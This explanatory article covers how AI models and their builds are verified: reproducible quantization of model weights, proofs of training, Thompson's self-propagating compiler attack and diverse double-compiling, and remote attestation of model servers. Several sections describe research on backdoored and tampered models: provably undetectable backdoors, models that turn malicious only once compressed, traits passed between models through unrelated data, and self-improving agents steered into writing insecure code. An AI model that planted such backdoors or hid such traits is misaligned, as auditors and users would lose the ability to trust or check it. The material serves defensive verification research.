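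A match shows that these bytes follow from this source code and these recorded inputs. Rebuilding would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because an outsider's machine, without the implant, would have produced a program with a different hash. Rebuilding xz from the release files that Jia Tan had signed would not have exposed the backdoor, because those files already contained the malicious script. Rebuilding from the public repository would have left out the script and given a different result.

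Reproducible Builds also summarises a paper by Muto and Suzaki, who raise the related objection that rebuilding can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. For example, if every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same malicious program. Muto and Suzaki propose recording which files a build reads, so that others can check the process without repeating it. This would help with unexpected inputs, but users would also have to trust the recording software.

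### Compressed models

Model weights are data rather than compiled code, but they also go through a conversion that others could repeat. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. To run a model on an ordinary computer, many people download a quantized copy, which stores most weights in about four bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes that copy.

In October 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reported how many of these conversions an outsider could repeat. It covered 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format for compressed models; the other two contained no weights. To pass, a repository had to offer the original weights and any calibration data, and record the version of the conversion software and the environment in which it ran.

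None of the 198 passed. For 148, the weights and calibration data were available, and only the record of the software version and environment was missing. GGUF has no field for that record, so the result partly reflects the format. The publishers could have put the information on their model cards, but only 19 cards gave the software version, and none gave the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

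A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to reproduce, because a determined outsider can guess. The researchers tried this with four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. From each they took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file. They first used only what the model card disclosed, then supplied two settings that the cards left out. A model's weights are stored in a few hundred tables called tensors, and the researchers compared the hash of each one. On x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, the results were:

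| Model | File | Tensors matched using the card alone | Tensors matched with both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | All 339 | All 339 |
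| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched exactly. The eighth came from an older version of the software, which compiles differently depending on the machine's processor, and none of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced the published file.

One of the missing settings was the quantization recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" did not fully specify it, because this publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard preset does. The finished file lists the precision of each tensor, so an outsider can read the recipe there and apply it.

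### Why the arithmetic matters

The other missing setting controls how the processor rounds. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and many processors can calculate a × b + c either in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused step, rounding only at the end. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The product is exactly 1.5129. In two steps, the machine rounds this to 1.51 before subtracting and gets 0, while in one step it gets 0.0029.

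The conversion software compresses the weights by dividing them into small blocks and choosing a scale for each block. It then stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by the scale. To find the best scale, it compares the errors that many candidates would cause. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the software chooses, and a different scale can change the numbers stored for the whole block.

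The researchers used llama.cpp to convert a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an x86 machine and on an Apple machine with an ARM processor. With default settings, the two machines produced different files for three of the four formats tested. All the differences were in the weights, so removing dates and folder names would not have made the files match. Compiling llama.cpp with fused arithmetic turned off made the files identical in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. A proposal to make this the default was still open in September 2026.

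On x86, the newer versions in the trial already ran without fused arithmetic, so the researchers only had to add the recipe. On ARM, they needed both settings and still matched only five of the eight files. In two more, a single tensor differed because the two processors stored different codes for all-zero blocks. The codes had the same numerical value but produced different hashes.

Calibration data makes a compressed model harder to rebuild. Before compressing a model, a publisher can run it on sample text to measure which weights matter most, so that the software preserves those more accurately. The researchers repeated this step for one model with the same text and software version. None of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the new measurements changed 141 of its 335 tensors. An outsider therefore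 needs the publisher's own measurement file, and the publisher has to commit to its hash.

### Signing the compressed file is not enough

The publisher's signature on the compressed file would not show that the file came from the developer's original weights, because a signature can't reveal changes made before signing.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* proposes that the publisher sign a list of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the measurement file, the environment, and other components such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results in a public log, so most users would not have to repeat it themselves. A match would show that the publisher had converted the original weights faithfully, but not that they were safe. Other researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision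 and maliciously once compressed, and an honest rebuilder would reproduce the malicious copy exactly.

Honest copies differ slightly, but a rebuilder who accepts small differences also leaves room for an attacker. By the study's estimate, someone could make about two million small, scattered changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model without exceeding the differences that honest machines produce. Scattered changes may do little harm, but the researchers also made much smaller, targeted changes that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the statistical tests caught these changes, though a byte-for-byte comparison would have.

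### Checking a sample of the blocks

A rebuilder could save work by repeating the conversion for only some of the blocks, chosen at random. If a file has N blocks, of which an attacker altered m, and the rebuilder checks k, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 blocks have been altered at random. For a 95% chance of finding one, e^(−km/N) must be at most 0.05, so km/N must be at least about 3, and k comes to about 3,000. This simple bound is slightly pessimistic. The exact formula gives about 2,590 checks, and 3,000 checks give a 97% chance.

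To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who changed a thousandth of the conversion, the rebuilder would have to repeat more than a quarter of it. If the attacker changed only one block, the same chance would require 9,500 checks. Each check also needs the matching part of the original weights, and if the only hash is an ordinary one of the whole file, the rebuilder has to download the whole file to verify that part. Sampling works well against widespread tampering or a careless publisher, but a rebuilder worried about a small, deliberate change should repeat the whole conversion.

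The study's evidence is fairly narrow. Nearly all of its exact matches came from one publisher and one family of models, on two types of machine. It tested only one conversion program, which runs on CPUs. Other compression methods run on GPUs, where exact repetition may be harder. The survey of 198 repositories covers more publishers, but it measures what they wrote down, and some of the files it counts as failures would probably match if someone tried enough environments.

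### Can anyone repeat the training?

For one model, the researchers also repeated an earlier step. They converted the developer's release to a 16-bit file, which exactly matched the one the publisher had compressed. If outsiders could also repeat the training that precedes this step, they could check a developer's claim that certain data produced certain weights.

Developers can fix some sources of variation, such as the order of the training data and the seeds of the random number generators. The arithmetic is harder to control, because computers round intermediate results and the order of additions can therefore change the answer. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) − 1000 gives 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but (1000 − 1000) + 4 gives 4. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and some operations add the parts in whatever order they finish. Changing the model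 or number of GPUs also changes how the work is split. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny early difference can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps. The documentation for PyTorch, the most widely used training software, warns that results may differ between versions and platforms even with identical seeds.

Hardware faults also make a training run harder to repeat exactly. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. It attributed six of them to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without raising an error. An exact repeat of a run would have to reproduce any such error that went unnoticed.

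Repeating a large training run is also expensive. Meta reports using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At an assumed two dollars an hour, repeating that run once would cost about $62 million. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders could not repeat their runs even if they had the money.

### Deterministic training

Training can be repeated exactly on a smaller scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had one party train at higher precision than necessary and record how it rounded close cases, so that a second party could round them the same way. They got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for both GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and an image model (23 million parameters).

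*Verde* (2025), by Arun and colleagues, makes different hardware perform arithmetic operations in the same order. A customer gives the same training job to several companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest, but has to pay for the training more than once.

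Running a model has also become easier to reproduce. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines that give a request the same result however many others the server is handling. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers. SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the approach, and its developers reported two reinforcement-learning runs of an eight-billion-parameter model with identical training curves. The approach made text generation about a third slower on average. Both runs used the same software and hardware setup, which is easier than matching a stranger's machine.

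Much of the research that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reviewed in October 2026 still concerns a model's answers rather than its training. A 2026 method by Cankaya audits answers by replaying them bit for bit. It could help show which weights a server used, but not where those weights came from.

### Proofs of training

A developer can reduce the computation needed for checking by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this for its Pythia models in 2023 and published the exact order of the training data. Each model has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of its 143,000-step training run, so an outsider can repeat one interval with less than 1% of the computation of the full run. But if a developer cheated in only one of the 143 intervals, checking ten at random would find it just 7% of the time.

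*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, turned this into a test of whether somebody had trained a model or stolen it. The verifier repeats the steps in which the weights changed most and accepts small differences, because hardware varies. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that attackers could exploit this tolerance to forge a proof with less computation than training requires. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, some of whom had helped design the original test, found forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different settings of the test. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks learn.

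Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed the data more directly in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Models temporarily fit recent training examples unusually well, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have just used. The developer also commits to its random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient data order later. The method detected all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but it relies on observed behaviour that a future attacker might learn to imitate.

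Cryptography can give a much stronger guarantee through zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built such a proof for training, called Kaizen. A verifier can check it in about 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

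A developer that finds all of these proofs impractical can still make a later check possible by publishing the hashes of its checkpoints, data files and training code during training, before it knows which interval an auditor will ask to repeat. The auditor can then rerun that interval on the same type of hardware, under a confidentiality agreement if the data is private.

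## When the compiler or the training process cannot be trusted

An auditor who repeats a build or part of a training run relies on software that an attacker may have altered. The hardest case is the compiler, which turns source code into a binary, the file that a processor runs. Developers usually build each new version of a compiler with an older version.

In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, wrote that an intruder could plant a trap door in the compiler that could "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled". Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read their report and built such a compiler. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, crediting an Air Force document whose title he could not find.

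### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built up the argument from two harmless facts:

1. A program can print its own source code. It stores most of its text as data, then prints that data once as code and once as data. Anything else its author puts in the program gets copied too.
2. A compiler's binary can contain information that is missing from its source. In the C language, for example, programmers write \v for a character whose code is 11. When developers first add \v to a C compiler that is itself written in C, they have to write the number 11, because the existing compiler would reject \v. Once they have installed the new compiler, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is then in no source file, but each new binary gets it from the previous one.
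3. A compiler can pass on an attack in the same way. Thompson's compiler recognised the source of the Unix login program and added a secret password. It also recognised the source of the compiler itself and added both changes. Thompson could then restore the original source, and anyone who compiled it with the altered binary got another altered binary.

"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", he concluded.

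In 2023, the programmer Russ Cox became the first person to ask Thompson for the code. Cox's account, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023), dates the code to June 1975 at the latest and gives its length as 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of that period. From the same clean compiler source, the original compiler produced a binary of 10,724 bytes and the altered one produced a binary of 12,918 bytes. When the larger binary compiled the clean source again, it produced an identical copy of itself.

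Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, wrote that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox pieced together a slightly different story from several retellings. In Cox's version, the group noticed that the compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually ended up with a clean version. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the attack without finding out what it was.

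### Why more rebuilders may not help

Suppose five organisations rebuild the company's safety filter with the same C compiler the company used, and all get the same hash as the company. They would get that hash whether the compiler was clean or corrupt, so the matches are not evidence of either, no matter how many there are.

Compiler developers have a similar problem. Many test a new compiler by having it compile its own source repeatedly and checking that the output stops changing. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but Wheeler points out that a malicious compiler can pass the test, as Thompson's did in Cox's simulation.

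### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler's remedy is diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer had sketched in a short online post in 1998. The tester needs the suspect binary, its source code and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, the developer claims to have produced the suspect compiler by having it compile its own source. The tester then takes three steps:

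1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, byte for byte.

If c(s, X) is the binary that compiler X produces from source s, A is the suspect binary and T is the second compiler, the test is whether

A = c(s, c(s, T))

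The intermediate compiler's bytes will differ from A's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if both compilers work correctly, the translations should behave the same. In Wheeler's example, two compilers turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, and both binaries print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another binary, so an untampered A and the intermediate compiler should produce identical output from the same source. If A contains a hidden change like Thompson's, the intermediate compiler lacks the change, because A played no part in building that compiler. The final binary then lacks it too, so it doesn't match A.

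If an older version produced the suspect compiler, the tester uses the older version's source in step 1. Wheeler gave a formal, computer-checked proof that the method works under certain assumptions, including these:

- The second compiler, the computer and the comparison tool contain nothing malicious that affects this test. They may have other faults.
- The second compiler handles every language feature that the source uses, including nonstandard ones.
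- The compiler that the source describes always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tester has the exact source and settings that the developer used.

The second compiler can be slow and limited, since it only has to compile one program correctly. It could even be a private one that no attacker has seen. Cox adds that the tester doesn't need to know which of the two compilers is suspect. If the results match, either both are clean or both contain the same backdoor. Suppose that whoever corrupted A had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of also corrupting the second compiler in a matching way. If honest compilers always matched, a match would be 100 times as likely if A were clean as if it were corrupted.

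### What Wheeler tested

Compilers that had not been tampered with did not always pass the comparison at first. Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The first comparison failed because tcc mishandled a certain conversion between number types and left two unused bytes unset when it stored some constants. After he worked around both problems, the files matched exactly.

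He then tested two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one honest and one with a Thompson-style attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the honest source. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the honest compiler but not the malicious one, and the differing bytes showed that the malicious compiler checked for a login program.

In an industrial-scale test, Wheeler checked GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's C compiler. His Linux distribution had not kept enough information to recreate its GCC binary, so he built his own. The result matched only after he reproduced the name of the original build folder and corrected a build script that reused an old library instead of recompiling it. Three newer versions of GCC did not compile easily with Intel's compiler.

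A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack until someone finds its cause. A match is much stronger evidence, but only that the binary corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to read the source, because a correct compiler will turn malicious source into a malicious binary. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version's source and is removed from the next, while the binaries continue to reproduce it. To catch this, he recommends testing every release before using it to build the next. In the GCC test, Wheeler also trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system. He could have included them with more work, but an attack on the processor would be harder to rule out.

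### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrappable builds remove the need for a trusted second compiler. They start from a binary small enough for a person to check by hand. This binary translates a simple notation into machine code, which is enough to build a slightly better translator, then a basic compiler, and eventually a modern one. People can read the source code used at every step.

In April 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build its packages from a 357-byte program in this way, using tcc and old versions of GCC as intermediate steps. The builds still ran on an existing Linux kernel and used a prebuilt interpreter to run the build scripts, so users had to trust those binaries too.

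The Go programming language has a shorter chain. Its compiler is written in Go, but each version can be built with an earlier one, back to Go 1.4, which is written in C. Cox, who works on Go, argues that a hidden backdoor cannot survive because no version has to compile itself. But starting the chain still requires a C compiler, and a corrupt one could recognise Go 1.4 and insert a change that survives every later version, though this would be difficult.

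### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Both remedies ultimately rely on someone reading source code. A model's closest equivalent is its training data and code, but reading those doesn't show how the finished weights will respond to every request. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some simple kinds of model, even complete access to the data and weights is not enough to reveal a backdoor.

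In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers a classifier h and secretly keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can take any application x and make a slightly different one, x′, perhaps by altering the last digits of the amount requested, so that

h(x′) = −h(x)

where +1 means approval and −1 rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. The proofs cover three cases:

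| Type of model | What the bank can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers only | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Random Fourier Features, an older method that fits a simple classifier to randomly chosen waves | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer and random weights | Weights, training data and random numbers | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard |

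In the first case, the classifier checks for a valid signature, which the altered application contains. Without the key, the bank cannot make such an application, so its tests will almost never find one. The proof does not cover a bank that can examine the weights and might notice the signature check.

In the other two cases, the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This undermines the rebuilding checks described earlier, because an auditor who repeats the training with the company's random numbers will get exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. A signature on those weights will also be valid.

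These are theorems about what a dishonest trainer could do. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors can be hidden as well in models made by other popular training methods. The classifiers in the last two rows are far simpler than a large language model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, which can spread unwanted behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a behaviour can spread even through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model,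 on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Traits could also pass from teacher to student through code and written reasoning. In the number experiments, a trait passed only if the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matching ones.

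Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one test, a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. They had trained the students with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

Later evidence suggests that it is more general, though often weak. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all the weights. They also tested teachers and students with different origins, comparing each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model:

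| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

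Even the small effects were far more common than chance would explain. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would have produced more than 586 only one time in twenty. But most of the models were small, the traits were preferences for animals, trees or colours, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

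Starting the student from an unrelated model is therefore only a partial safeguard. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) also reports transfer into an independently trained model that shared only the teacher's tokenizer.

Reading the training data may not help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. In three versions of Pythia, the random lists produced 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo they produced 5–36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt mattered more in that model.

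### Where the comparison with Thompson breaks down

Thompson's compiler copied a program exactly, so the hundredth copy worked as well as the first. Traits passed through training usually weaken. Vo and colleagues gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and passed it down ten generations, training each model only on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. An untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The figures come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because most of their teachers' answers passed the filter for numeric answers. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left little to train on and the trait died out.

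A trait that seems to have disappeared may still be present. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the original teachers' direction on every test question. Vo and colleagues needed access to those teachers to measure the shift, and an outside auditor would probably not have it.

Traits can also fade when the training text displays them openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on the outputs of predecessors with traits such as flattery and superstitious optimism. The traits mostly held steady or faded, and grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used generated documents. However, they grew reliably when the researchers kept updating one model to prefer its own recent answers. This growth mostly stopped when each round restarted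 from the original model.

### When AI writes the code for the next AI

AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories, which brings the comparison closer to Thompson's original case. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) notes that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, substantially writes its own later versions, although people review them.

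Roesner and Kohno tested whether someone who controlled only an agent's practice tasks could make later versions of it write insecure code. They used three experimental agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after attempting a set of such tasks. In one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, later versions often switched off a standard security check on web connections, even in ordinary tasks. The flaw often survived further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

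The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. It failed with some flaws and some models, and one agent became vulnerable only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which an attacker in their scenario could not have done. A reviewer could also have found the insecure code in a tool that the same agent had written for itself, whereas Thompson's change did not appear in the source.

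### A second compiler for training?

Diverse double-compiling works because two correct compilers should turn the same source into programs that behave identically. But even without tampering, two training runs with different random seeds produce different weights and somewhat different answers, so a mismatch would not show that anyone had cheated.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer instead prove it ran the agreed method with random numbers it could not choose. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. This would block the backdoors that depend on tampered random numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, as with the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. The approach also suits only customers who choose the method and data themselves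 and rent just the computing power. Customers who buy access to a finished language model have usually left those choices to the developer.

A customer could instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make their signature-based backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor triggered by small changes to the input, but the customer has to know roughly how small those changes are. A trainer who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

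For traits passed between models, Tang and colleagues recommend examining the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. In their experiments, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference. Often only the teacher's developer has those documents.

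## Checking a remote attestation from protected hardware

A customer can check the developer's signature on a model's weights and an outsider's rebuild of the safety filter, but still not know whether the company's server has loaded those weights or that filter. Remote attestation can help because hardware in the server, rather than the company's own software, measures what the server loads and signs the result with a key that the company cannot read.

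The hardware provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. Early TEEs could hold only small programs written for them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can run ordinary software in them. A zero-knowledge proof could also show which model produced an answer, but MIRI notes that it would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

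### From loading to a checked answer

Suppose that the company from the earlier examples runs its model server in a TEE. A full check goes as follows:

1. The company loads a software image, which contains the operating system and the server program, into the TEE.
2. The hardware measures the image as it loads.
3. The customer's software sends a fresh random number.
4. The program in the TEE requests an attestation report. The hardware fills in the measurement, the random number and any short piece of data that the program supplies, and signs the whole report.
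5. The customer's software checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it. Each certificate vouches for the next key, starting from one that belongs to the chip maker, such as AMD or Intel. With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the chain starts from the cloud provider instead.
6. It compares the measurement with a reference value. It should also check that the firmware is up to date and that debugging features, which could let the operator look inside, are off.
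7. It confirms that the report belongs to this connection or this reply.

Without the last check, the company could forward every customer's random number to one server that passes attestation and answer the actual questions from another machine. To prevent this, the program in the TEE creates an encryption key and includes the key's hash in the report. The customer encrypts each request so that only the program holding that key can read it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes such a check, which a customer can complete before sending any data.

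An auditor who examines a reply months later needs a report tied to the reply itself. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, have the program compute

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the request and r the reply. The hardware signs d together with the measurement m, so anyone who has the request, the reply and the report can recompute d and compare. But the hardware signs whatever value of d it receives. The auditor also has to know that the code with measurement m computes d from the real request and reply.

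Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried a similar scheme on a software imitation of a security chip. The check accepted a correct report and rejected attempts in which Sokolov changed the model's measurement, replayed an old report, or attached a different output to a valid report. Because the imitation chip provides no real protection, the trial shows only that the protocol works as designed.

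### Including the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the processor that provides the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to extend protection to the GPU, one of which uses GPUs with their own isolation, encryption and attestation, such as NVIDIA's H100. The processor and the GPU exchange encrypted data, and each can produce evidence about itself. The program in the processor's TEE can check the GPU's evidence before sending the GPU anything, and a customer who knows that program's code can rely on it to do so.

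An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the TEE so that nothing else on the machine can use it. Data then travels to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

Remote attestation can leave out the GPU. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that auditors of Meta's AI service for WhatsApp initially found no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs. A user's phone could have accepted a flawless report about the processor while an unprotected GPU handled the messages.

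### Including the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the TEE run a general-purpose loader that receives encrypted weights after it starts. One loader can run many models without changes, so the measurement is the same whichever model the company loads. The company could truthfully attest its loader and then load a cheaper model.

The report provides evidence about the model only if the weights are measured separately. The loader can hash the weights and include the result in the report, or it can compare them with an expected hash stored in the image and reject any that don't match. Sokolov notes that not every operator does this today. The system prompt and the filter's settings need to be measured in the same way.

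If the weights are open, the customer can compare the hash with the one the developer signed. Nobody outside the developer has a copy of a closed model to hash. The customer can still learn that today's model is the one that answered last month, or the one an auditor tested, but must trust the developer for anything else about it.

### What the hash stands for

A measurement identifies a software image but doesn't show what the software does. If a server program secretly copies every conversation, the hardware will sign its measurement too.

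Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest three ways to connect the measurement to code that people have read. Outsiders can rebuild the image and compare hashes if every step is reproducible, including the final packaging. If that fails, they can use tools for analysing compiled programs to compare the published image with the source code. Or the company can use an image from an independent project that others have already checked. Rebuilding is still difficult in practice. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security company that worked for Meta, reports progress towards reproducible builds but not full reproducibility.

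Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service that encrypts customers' data while its models process it. A separate Intel service appraises the attestation evidence, so Cohere is not vouching for itself. Intel can confirm that the evidence is genuine, but a customer who wants to know whether the server keeps logs also needs the code. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cohere planned to publish all of its serving software so that independent auditors could look for logging and leaks.

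A public log of measurements is useful even before anyone has examined the code. If customers' software accepts only measurements in the log, the company cannot give one customer a special version without leaving a record of it.

### How four companies do it

Apple, Google, Meta and Anthropic designed their systems mainly to keep users' data private, including from the companies themselves. A service can keep that data private without telling customers which model is answering.

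| Design | Who appraises the attestation | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Published software images and a public log of measurements |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | Hashes of server programs; more for auditors whom Google admits |
| Meta's Private Processing | The WhatsApp app | A log of images and prompt hashes, kept by Cloudflare |
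| Anthropic's research design | A server that holds the decryption keys | A published description |

In a 2024 security blog post, Apple described a design in which the device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple committed to publishing the matching software images within 90 days of logging them, and researchers can run these images on their own computers. A malicious release could therefore operate for a while before anyone outside Apple had a copy, but it would leave permanent evidence. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to examine much of the system as compiled software.

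Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for tasks too large for a phone. The phone relies on Google to appraise these servers. It trusts a Google public key built into its software. Inside Google, a system called Borg Prime appraises each server's attestation and issues a token, and a key store decrypts the phone's data only for a server with a valid token.

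The security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing this system for Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the system protects users well against rogue employees, and that it would expose their data only if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this risk unavoidable because whoever builds the chips could add a hidden way to get data out, and the known methods of computing on encrypted data are far too slow.

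That argument is convincing for the chips but weaker for the software. Google would need time and many people to alter a chip, whereas Borg Prime could approve an altered server program at once, and the phone would not detect the change. If the phone itself compared measurements with a public log, as Apple's devices do, such a change would be much harder for Google to hide.

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before using them, and in November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised a component. Anderson and colleagues found that the instructions for auditors did not explain how to recognise the right signing keys, so a program signed with an attacker's key would have passed. The review did not cover the AMD-based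 platform that protects the service's ordinary servers.

Meta aims for any attempt to weaken the protection to either stop the service or become publicly discoverable, according to its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Cloudflare, an outside internet infrastructure company, maintains logs of the TEE images and of hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Logging the prompt hashes helps reveal changes to the prompts that a log of programs alone would miss.

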